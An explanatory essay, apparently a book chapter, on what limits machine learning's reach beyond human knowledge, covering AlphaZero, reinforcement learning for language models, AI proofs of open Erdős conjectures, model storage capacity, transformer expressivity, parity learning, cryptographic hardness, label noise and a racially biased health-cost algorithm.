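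These patterns may not be entirely invisible to people. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered copies of a picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. They were sensitive to a cue they would have said wasn't there, so the boundary of human perception is harder to draw than the phrase "features that people cannot see" implies.

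### A class of antibiotics

Chemists can check a model's prediction about a compound by testing the compound itself. This is a more independent check than is possible for a prediction about a retina, which can be tested only against more photographs that may share the quirks of the first set. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Felix Wong and colleagues (2023) measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and how toxic they were to human cells. They trained networks on these measurements and used the networks to rate about 12 million other compounds.

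They also searched each promising molecule for the parts responsible for its high rating, and grouped the molecules by those parts. They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. One group worked against bacteria that resist existing antibiotics, including MRSA, and reduced MRSA infections in mice. The networks learned from how bacteria responded in a dish, not from chemists' opinions, and laboratory tests confirmed the prediction on compounds outside the training data. Such tests are stronger evidence than held-back cases alone, though success in mice doesn't establish that a drug will work in people.

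### Learning from the rules of a game

DeepMind's program AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games. Its programmers supplied the rules, and it learned to play through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the results of the model's own actions.

AlphaZero has a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). At the start of training, these outputs are practically random. To choose a move, the program explores possible continuations, each time following the move with the highest score:

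score of a move = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move so far, and P is the probability the network gives that move. N is the number of continuations explored from the position, n is the number of those that began with that move, and c controls how readily the program tries moves it has explored less.

Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has explored 55 continuations. The network gave move A a probability of 0.6 and move B only 0.1. A's average value is 0.1 after 50 tries, and B's is 0.4 after 5. The scores are about 0.23 for A and 0.59 for B, so the program looks further into B. If B continues to do well, it will end up with most of the tries even though the network first rated it poorly.

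During training, AlphaZero explores 800 continuations for each move and then plays one of the moves it visited most. When the game ends, the training program adjusts the network so that its value for each position is closer to the actual result and its move probabilities are closer to the share of visits the search gave each move. The network therefore learns to predict what a search would have found without running one. The next search starts from these better predictions and finds even better moves, which become the next training targets.

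Training AlphaZero to play chess took nine hours on thousands of specialised chips and 44 million games. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so it won by searching more selectively. But 60,000 a second is still far more than any person can consider.

An experiment with AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, tested the trained network with and without search. The program had a Go rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. The version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 was rated 3,739, so the superhuman play needed both the network and search. The same researchers trained another network of the same design on the moves of human experts. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network could beat it after about a day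 of training. The self-taught network was playing well by rules that differed from the experts', and researchers have since taught grandmasters some of AlphaZero's chess concepts.

None of this conflicts with the data processing inequality. The rules of chess already determine which moves are best, so AlphaZero needed a way to do some of an enormous calculation, but no further information about the world. The networks trained on retinas did need such information, because they could not have learned how men's and women's eyes differ without photographs and records.

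### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, draw a general argument from this history in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that language models owe their breadth to human data, but that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most sources of high-quality data that could improve a strong model. Human data also cannot contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs, because people don't know them yet. But a system that acts and observes the results generates its own data, which improves as the system does.

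Silver and Sutton also think that human judgement can limit a model even after it has stopped imitating people. If the people whose preferences train a reward model reject a plan because it looks odd, the system learns to avoid such plans, even ones that would have worked. They want the reward to come from consequences instead, such as an exam result or a measured level of carbon dioxide.

Their example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated some 100 million more by trial and error, using a proof checker to identify the valid ones. Physics World quotes Silver as saying that supplying existing human knowledge doesn't answer how AI "can learn for itself to solve problems".

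Human data can contain new discoveries if "contain" includes what the data imply. Silver and Sutton's claim that it can't does hold for facts that human records don't determine, because only new observations can supply those. The medical networks exceeded human perception using data that hospitals had collected for other purposes, but the antibiotic networks needed new experiments.

Games are also an unusually favourable case for their programme, because learning from experience can take a model beyond human knowledge only as fast as results arrive. A chess program can play millions of games a day, and the rules determine who won, but a drug trial takes years and may not measure the outcome that matters.

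### Does reinforcement learning add anything to a language model?

Developers now train most leading language models further with a simpler form of reinforcement learning. They give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Because nobody supplies a solution to copy, the model could in principle find methods that no person uses. But it starts from a base model that learned from human text, and training can only reward what the model has tried.

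Yang Yue and colleagues argue, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), that this training mostly makes a model more reliable at what its base model could already do. Their evidence is a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Researchers usually draw a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

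pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. For a model that solves a problem with probability p each time, the true value is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Take a test with two problems. The base model solves the easy one 30% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time. After training, the model solves the easy one 90% of the time and the hard one never. Their average scores are:

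| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model performs far better on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it given enough attempts, because training removed a rare success along with many failures. Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover across several model families in tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. They also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions some of the time. On this reading, reinforcement learning has much the same effect as low-temperature sampling. Training on a stronger model's outputs, however, did add new patterns of reasoning.

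However, a high pass@k can overstate what a base model can do. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses blindly has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. This matters less in programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes the tests. More fundamentally, a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts the base model would eventually solve almost any problem. Whether it "could already do" something therefore depends on how many attempts it gets.

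That choice matters most for long solutions. Suppose a proof has 200 steps, and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model will succeed 13% of the time. Training only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but in practice nobody could have obtained the finished proof from the base model.

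Other researchers report gains that sharpening can't easily explain. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. On some tasks it beat its base model at every k they tried, including on problems that the base model never solved. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied two operations in a row. The model learned to combine operations it had never seen together and to handle longer chains than it had practised. Training it to copy correct solutions did not teach it to do this. A model only partly acquired the same kind of ability from the worked examples about screenwriters and awards.

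*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also contradicts Yue and colleagues. A curriculum usually orders problems from easier to harder, which addresses an obvious weakness of reinforcement learning. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts during training, it will almost certainly fail every time and learn nothing from that problem. Practicing on easier problems first could help it succeed often enough to learn from the harder one.

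The two sets of results are compatible. Yue and colleagues showed that common training methods in 2025 tended to narrow the range of approaches a model would try, but this is not a limit of reinforcement learning in general. AlphaZero learned to play starting from random moves, but it had an exploratory search that could correct the network's initial evaluations, and a game that always produced a result to learn from. A language model that almost never tries the right approach has neither advantage unless its developers provide a substitute.

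### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of whether a model can go beyond its sources, because there is no solution for it to copy. The evaluation organisation Epoch AI runs several such tests. In its *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, the solved problem was a conjecture that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and failed to prove in several attempts. Brian planned to write up the AI's solution for publication. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) states that by July 2026 AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics, and gives the example of the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

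Mathematicians' use of AI rose quickly over the same period. Epoch AI's *AI in math* (2026) finds that 25% of new mathematics preprints mentioned AI in their acknowledgements in August 2026, up from 4% in April. In 6%, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

These successes don't show how often AI fails, because companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive results. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, therefore gave five models the same 68 conjectures, all of which the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied and which were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. Each model had one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two of the 68.

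The total had grown to 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many came at once in October, when OpenAI released over 700 proofs. This total can't be compared directly with the 3%, because it includes attempts with larger budgets and different methods.

The strength of the checking varies. In Epoch AI's own tests, a model has to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. A separate program then confirms that the proof establishes exactly the given conjecture or its negation, and uses only permitted axioms. A person still has to check that the formal statement expresses the original problem, and Bloom reviewed every statement that Epoch AI had generated itself. Requiring a Lean proof makes a false success very unlikely, but it also makes the test harder, since a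 model may find a correct argument and fail to formalise it.

Epoch AI links to Lean proofs and papers for the solutions in OpenAI's release, so other people can rerun the proofs. But OpenAI warned that the results in the release without formal proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026).

There is good evidence that the models didn't simply recall the solutions. Nobody had published a proof of any of the 68 conjectures when Epoch AI assembled them, and the latest published training cutoff of any model it has tested is June 2026. The models had no internet access during the tests, but they did have a library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A verified proof of an open conjecture is a result that no person had, but a model might still have reached it by combining published methods from the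 library or its training.

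## Limits set by model size and computation

Even an AI system that proves an open conjecture has a fixed number of parameters and does limited computation for each word it writes. People call both limits "capacity", but that word can mean how much a model can store, which rules it could compute with ideal parameters, or which rules training will actually find. A network may be able to store and compute a rule, yet never learn it in any practical amount of training.

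### How much a model can store

Measuring how much a model can store requires data that contain a known amount of information and that no rule could shorten. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and wrote these facts as English sentences. There were 300 universities, so specifying one takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. All the attributes together take 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

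The amount a model has learned about a fact depends on the probability it gives to the right answer:

bits stored = log₂(number of possible values) + log₂ P(correct value)

A model that gives the right university a probability of 100% has all 8.2 bits. At 50% it has 7.2 bits, and at 1 in 300 it has none. Allen-Zhu and Li added up these amounts and the information in the names, then divided the total by the number of parameters.

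When each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared only 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. The design of the network made little difference when training was long enough. Rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 8 after training barely changed capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the models stored only a twentieth as much about facts that appeared 100 times as they did without the junk. Adding a marker at the start of each useful passage raised this to half as much.

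In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carried 11 bits, and each sequence 704. Because the sequences followed no rule, a model could predict them better than chance only by storing them. As the researchers added sequences, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences.

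A billion parameters can store 450 megabytes at 3.6 bits each, or 250 megabytes at 2 bits each. Even at 2 bits, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. But this capacity is very small compared with the amount of text that developers train on. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store one bit for every 520 tokens, so it can't be predicting most of that text correctly from memory.

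### Why the estimates differ

Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, although their models also had to learn the sentences around them and the several tokens that make up most names. Morris and colleagues instead counted every token.

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) measured capacity again using bare facts such as "Paris, capital of, France", with one token for each name. The researchers searched much harder for good training settings, showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times, and got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger datasets. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) applied the random-data method to another small transformer and got only 0.785 bits per parameter.

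*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two original estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits. Song and Ye's result falls well outside that range, so the figure probably depends on the design, the data and the training as well as the number of parameters. All these figures are lower bounds, because a better training method might store more in the same network.

Basareh and colleagues also report that capacity grows exponentially with a model's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. This claim leaves out the embedding table, which stores the starting numbers for every token in the vocabulary, so it does not show that a tiny network can hold an enormous amount. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits. Outside the table, the network had only 4,617 parameters, so each would have had to store about 152 bits, but an ordinary parameter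 is a 16-bit or 32-bit number. Most of the information must therefore have been in the table, which held 99% of the parameters.

For similar reasons, some theorems about storage have little bearing on real models. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer can memorise N labels with about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. But a million yes-or-no labels contain a million bits, so 1,000 parameters would have to hold about 1,000 bits each.

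### When the data do not fit

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with web text, which does contain regularities. Their models memorized small datasets more or less completely. As the dataset size approached a model's capacity, the model's predictions on new text got worse, but they improved quickly once the dataset exceeded that capacity. This pattern is known as double descent. One possible explanation is that a model without room to store each example separately has to find something the examples share, which would push it from memorizing towards learning a rule.

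A model with room to store every answer it sees won't necessarily do so. Song and Ye trained models on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Each model trained on half the possible problems and was tested on the other half. Song and Ye estimated that many small models could have stored all the answers they saw, but these models started solving new problems as soon as they had learned the old ones. Only larger models memorised the answers first and learned to solve new problems later.

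Song and Ye's explanation is that as models get larger, the time they take to memorise the answers falls more steeply than the time they take to find the rule, so beyond a certain size they memorise first. For several versions of the task, the smallest successful models had slightly too few parameters to store the answers, so they must have found a rule shorter than the list of answers.

Recording which adjective normally comes first in each of the 2.7 million adjective pairs takes one bit per pair. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the whole list would fit in about 760,000 parameters, a tiny part of a model with billions. Limited capacity therefore can't have forced large language models to learn a rule for adjective order. If they did learn one, it was probably because the rule was easier to learn than the list, or because the training text left out too many pairs.

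### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone reads out a list of swaps, such as first and fourth, then second and fifth. The rule for finding the ball is easy to state: if a swap moves the ball's cup, the ball moves too. Applying the rule takes one small step per swap, and each step depends on the one before.

A transformer processes text in layers. Each layer updates the numbers stored at every position in the text at once, using information from earlier positions. A model with 40 layers therefore gets 40 rounds of updating before it outputs the next token, whether it is tracking a ball through ten swaps or ten thousand. It could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, covering 1,024 swaps in ten rounds instead of following the ball one swap at a time. But the number of rounds needed would still grow with the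 number of swaps, and no known method avoids this.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) summarises a theorem that makes this intuition precise. The theorem covers transformers that have a fixed number of layers and store numbers with a precision that grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. If such a transformer answers immediately, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, a size that grows no faster than some power of the input's length, and gates that can count how many of their inputs are on.

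Following the ball is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, which most experts believe is larger than TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, every transformer, whatever its parameters, will get some sufficiently long lists wrong. It may still be correct on every list it receives in practice.

The result doesn't depend much on the details of the model. *Let Me Think!* (2025) concludes that transformers with the standard attention mechanism probably can't determine in one pass whether two points in a network are connected. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer immediately inside TC⁰.

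Making the model wider barely helps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a model with a fixed number of layers would probably need a width that grows faster than any power of the input's length to get beyond TC⁰. A model can solve the network problem if its number of layers grows in proportion to the logarithm of the length, as the method of combining pairs would require. A lack of successive steps may also partly explain why the models that predicted Rule 30 four steps ahead failed at 48.

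### Writing down intermediate steps

A model can avoid the problem by writing down where the ball is after every swap. Each new position depends only on the last one written and the next swap, which a few layers can handle. The model also makes a full pass through its layers for every step it writes, so a longer list gets more computation. How far this extends its reach depends on the number of steps:

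| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n (10 steps for 1,000 tokens) | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to n | The position of the ball, and any other process that moves between a fixed number of states |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
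| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves the result in the second row, Merrill and Sabharwal prove those in the third and fourth, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* gives the last. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions assume an idealised form of attention that averages exactly over the best-matching positions. They also slightly change which positions a token can attend to and how the model rescales its numbers. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports a related result that models with fixed precision can use T written steps to simulate any circuit of T gates that each compute something like "and" or "or".

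These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Tacit rules pose a further difficulty, because people don't write down steps they aren't aware of taking. The training text contains "big red ball" but no record of how the writer chose the order. If such a rule needed many successive steps, a model would have to invent them. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers might teach it to do this.

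### A rule that gives no partial credit

One parity rule labels a string of 20 random bits 1 if the number of ones in ten particular places is odd, and 0 if it is even. Anyone who knows the places can state the rule in a sentence, but a model that learns from examples has to discover which ten places matter.

Finding some of the places doesn't help. Suppose a learner has found nine. The tenth is 0 in half of all strings and 1 in the other half, and changing it always changes the label, so a guess based on the other nine is right exactly half the time. Any other wrong set of places does equally badly. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, express this by writing each bit and label as 1 or −1, so that the parity of a set of places is the product of its bits:

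E[parity of the guessed places × label] = 1 if the guess is exactly right, and 0 otherwise

There are 184,756 ways to choose ten places out of 20. Exactly one of them correlates with the answer, so a learner that only measures correlations cannot tell when a wrong choice is close to the right one.

The examples contain enough information to determine the rule. A wrong set agrees with each new label half the time, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 30 examples, the chance that any wrong set remains is about 1 in 6,000, and a computer can check all 184,756 sets in a moment. With 100 bits and 50 relevant places, about 110 examples are enough, but there are roughly 10²⁹ sets to check.

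Ordinary training adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers the average loss. It has trouble learning a rule that depends on k of n places when no partial solution does better than guessing, because the average then provides almost no information about which direction that is. Methods that learn only from averages with a constant level of noise provably need on the order of nᵏ measurements to find the k relevant places, even though about k × log n examples contain enough information to identify them. Barak and colleagues describe this limit as applying to gradient-based training of a network of any design.

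Networks can still learn small parity rules. Barak and colleagues tested simple networks, transformers and some unusual designs on strings of 10 to 30 bits with two to four relevant places. With the right settings, nearly all combinations of network and task reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of attempts. The error typically stayed near chance for most of training and then fell suddenly. Training gradually strengthened the influence of the relevant places before the error improved, so the networks weren't just guessing until they got lucky. But the number of steps rose steeply with the number of relevant places, so this doesn't offer a way to learn a parity of 50 places.

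Parity is easy to compute because it only requires counting, which circuits in TC⁰ can do. It is also easy to learn if the labels contain no mistakes. Each example is then an equation about which bits matter, and a program can solve the equations by Gaussian elimination. With about 100 bits, it needs only slightly more than 100 examples. But if even a very small share of the labels are wrong, Gaussian elimination fails, and researchers believe that every method then needs a number of steps that grows roughly as n to a power proportional to k, where n is the number of bits and k is the number that matter.

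Parity would be much easier to learn if each example also recorded whether the running total was odd or even after each relevant place. The first record would depend on a single place, and each later record would depend only on the one before it and one more place. The learner could then find the rule by checking at most 20 places for each of ten records, or 200 checks in all. But only someone who knows the rule can write these records, so they can't be provided for a rule nobody has noticed.

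### Rules that cryptography hides

A particular kind of learning method cannot learn parity. Kearns and Valiant (1994) showed more broadly, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, that there are simple rules that no efficient method can learn, if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as they seem.

The idea comes from public-key encryption. Alice publishes a program that anyone can use to encrypt a message to her, and keeps the decryption key secret. In a toy version of the RSA cipher, the sender raises a number to the 17th power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 3,233, so 65 becomes 2,790. Alice recovers 65 by raising 2,790 to the 2,753rd power and again keeping the remainder after dividing by 3,233. She can state that rule in one sentence, and a computer can apply it almost instantly.

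Suppose an eavesdropper, Eve, wants to learn to decrypt from examples. She can make as many correctly labelled examples as she likes by encrypting messages of her choice with Alice's public program and pairing each result with the original message. If any efficient method could learn the decryption rule from these pairs, Eve could use it to read Alice's messages, and the cipher would be useless. In the toy version she could store all 3,233 cases, but real keys are hundreds of digits long, so there are far too many cases to store.

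Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest kinds of rule that could hide a cipher in this way and found three: formulas built from "and", "or" and "not"; machines that read an input while moving between a limited number of states; and circuits of fixed depth whose gates count their inputs, which they describe as simplified neural networks. A method that could efficiently learn every rule of any one of these kinds could also break RSA and factor certain large numbers. This holds even if the method does only slightly better than guessing, and however it represents the rule it learns.

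The result rests on unproven cryptographic assumptions. It also concerns methods that must work for every rule of a given kind and every distribution of examples, so many individual rules may still be easy to learn. Angluin and Kharitonov's *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* shows that, under similar assumptions, the formulas and the fixed-depth circuits remain hard to learn even when the learner can choose its own cases. Experiments can supply information that existing records lack, but the learner may still be unable to work out the rule.

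Some rules, such as parity, can be stated in one sentence but are practically impossible to learn from examples. Kambhampati's complaint about systems that relearn what people could have told them is strongest for rules like these. Other rules are easier to learn than to state. A network can learn to tell a man's retina from a woman's, but nobody has yet stated a rule that does it nearly as well.

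People learn adjective order and most other tacit skills from examples, so we know these skills can be learned that way. Partial knowledge of such rules also tends to be useful. Someone who knows only that size comes before colour already gets many phrases right. There is no such evidence for regularities that nobody has noticed. Some may be faint but additive, like the small differences between retinas, and a model can learn those gradually. Others may depend on many factors at once, as parity does, and both people and models could examine the data without finding them.

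### Whether larger models escape these limits

In *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025), György, Lattimore and colleagues doubt that scale alone will fix failures on rules that are easy to state. They list language models' errors in counting, simple ciphers, and arithmetic problems that require only small numbers and an understanding of family relations. Newer models often avoid the reported errors, but people then find similar ones. When researchers trained transformers on long addition or multiplication, the models never generalised perfectly to longer numbers.

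György and colleagues attribute this to the goal of training. A model trained to make few errors on average can still fail on rare cases. Suppose a model fails on every sum of two 20-digit numbers in which all 20 columns carry. It will still get more than 99.999% of random sums right, so testing it on random sums probably won't reveal the fault. They want researchers to aim for exact learning, in which a rule counts as learned only if the model applies it correctly to every valid input. They prove that even for some very simple rules, common training methods need an enormous number of examples to learn the rule exactly, unless someone tailors the method and the examples to it.

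A model can be large enough to compute a rule and still not learn it. In one cited experiment, transformers with enough capacity to represent a simple reasoning procedure got perfect scores on new problems from the training distribution, but did no better than chance on problems from a different distribution. A larger model would not obviously have helped, because the original could already represent the procedure.

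Many of their examples come from models that developers have since replaced, and AI systems have now proved conjectures that were open for decades. Although every step of a proof must be right, these successes don't show that the model itself has learned to reason without error, because a system can make many mistakes on the way to a proof if a checker such as Lean rejects them.

Systems can also get past some of these limits without more parameters. A model can follow the ball through a longer list of swaps by writing out more steps. A model that can write and run a program could solve an error-free parity problem by Gaussian elimination, without learning that parity in its parameters. Neither approach would let it decrypt Alice's messages from examples if the assumptions behind her cipher hold. If computers became fast enough to threaten her key, she could choose a longer one.

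## Limits set by the data

Eve's examples were all correctly labelled, and she could make as many as she liked. People who train models on real records rarely have data this good. Some labels are wrong, the recorded quantity may not be the one that matters, and whole kinds of case may be missing. A larger dataset fixes some of these defects, but with others it only makes the model fit the wrong rule more closely.

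### Labels that are wrong at random

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from the results of luggage searches. Occasionally a search misses contraband or finds some that was planted on an innocent traveller. In this example, each result is wrong with the same probability η, whoever the traveller is. The official considers many possible rules and keeps the one that disagrees with the fewest results.

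A rule can disagree with a result because the rule is wrong and the result right, or the other way round. If the rule misjudges a fraction R of travellers, then

disagreement = R × (1 − η) + (1 − R) × η = η + R × (1 − 2η)

The correct rule has an R of zero, so it disagrees with a fraction η of the results. As long as η is below one half, every worse rule disagrees more often. Random errors therefore don't change which rule fits best on average, but they do narrow its lead. The table shows what happens to a rival rule that misjudges 10% of travellers:

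| Wrong labels | Correct rule disagrees | Rival rule disagrees | Gap in points | Examples needed, relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 8 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 40% | 42% | 2 | 25 |
| 45% | 45% | 46% | 1 | 100 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

The last column comes from the factor 1/(1 − 2η)². Chance variation in a measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so a gap one-fifth as wide takes 25 times as many examples to detect.

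Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the full result. With N candidate rules, the official has a probability of at least 1 − δ of choosing one with an error below ε if the number of examples is at least

m = 2 × ln(2N/δ) / (ε² × (1 − 2η)²)

With a million candidate rules, about 5,500 examples are enough for a 95% chance of an error below 10% when 10% of the labels are wrong, and about 87,500 are enough when 40% are wrong. Tighter analyses require fewer examples but still include a factor for label noise. In a bound that *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) uses, this factor multiplies the number of examples that error-free labels would require. By the same paper's formulas, paying several workers to label each case and taking the majority costs slightly more than buying single labels for more cases.

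The official doesn't need to know the error rate in advance. The correct rule disagrees with the results exactly as often as the results are wrong, so the lowest disagreement rate among all the rules is an estimate of η. But Angluin and Laird prove that finding the rule with that rate is probably intractable in general, even for rules that only join features with "and". As with parity, the examples may contain enough information to identify the rule even when finding it is impractical.

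### Errors with a pattern

The formula assumes that every case is equally likely to be mislabeled, which is unrealistic because a blurry X-ray is harder to label than a sharp one. Diochnos describes a weaker assumption called Massart noise, in which the error rate can vary from case to case but always stays below one half. The correct label is then the more common one for each kind of case, so the correct rule still fits the data best.

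If wrong labels outnumber correct ones for even one kind of case, a wrong rule can fit the data best. Angluin and Laird give a small example, adapted here with different numbers. Suppose 1,000 patients all have the same disease, 900 in its common form and 100 in a rare form. Doctors miss 5% of the common cases and 60% of the rare ones. The correct rule, which counts both forms as the disease, disagrees with 45 + 60 = 105 records. A rule that recognises only the common form disagrees with 45 + 40 = 85. Only about a tenth of the records are wrong, but the wrong rule fits the data better than the correct one, and it would still do so with ten million such records.

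Deliberate sabotage is even worse when the saboteur can choose both the cases and their labels in some of the examples. Diochnos shows that no learner can guarantee an error below ε for every rule and every distribution of cases if the saboteur controls a share of at least ε/(1 + ε), which for a 10% error is one example in 11. For instance, suppose two rules differ on only one kind of case, which makes up 10% of the honest examples. On average, 11 examples include ten honest ones, one of which is of that kind. The saboteur makes the eleventh another case of that kind with the opposite label, so the data look the same whichever rule is true.

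### Predicting costs instead of illness

Labels can also accurately record the wrong thing. A proxy label is a recorded quantity that developers use as the training target in place of the one that matters. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find the patients with the greatest health needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses. Its proxy for need was the cost of a patient's care the following year, which it predicted from a year of the patient's insurance claims, with race left out.

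The data included the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

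The algorithm predicted spending well. Black and White patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs, which at the median score were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reason, the algorithm had captured a rule about how much the system spends on people, and that rule rates a Black patient as healthier than an equally sick White patient. More claims data would only have improved its spending predictions.

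To estimate the effect on patients, a simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. This raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained new models on the hospital's own data, changing only the label. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The switch made the model worse at predicting cost, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending instead of 16.5%. Otherwise the models performed about equally well, so the developers would have had little reason to suspect the label from ordinary measures of accuracy.

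Human review didn't solve the problem either. Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions after seeing the scores, and 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black, compared with 18.3% if enrolment had depended on the score alone. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that could identify the less biased label using as few as 1,024 patients' records, but it can only choose among recorded labels.

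### Asking the patient instead of the radiologist

In 2021, some of the same researchers tried a better label, this time for knee X-rays. Radiologists grade the severity of osteoarthritis on a standard scale that doctors developed decades ago in White British populations. Many patients whose X-rays look mild on this scale are in severe pain. Black patients in particular report much more pain than their grades suggest. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress.

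The researchers trained a network to predict how much pain each patient reported in the X-rayed knee, rather than the radiologists' grades. A network trained on the grades might grade more consistently than any one radiologist, just as Goldberg's formulas were more consistent than psychologists, but it would miss whatever the grading scale leaves out. The researchers used 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients for training and tested the network on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 others.

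The network's predictions explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades. The network's advantage was much larger in explaining the gap between Black patients and other patients, which was 10.6 points on the pain scale. Comparing patients with the same grade reduced the gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while comparing patients with the same network score reduced it by 43%, to 6.1. Much of the unexplained pain was therefore correlated with something visible in the knee that the standard scale doesn't measure.

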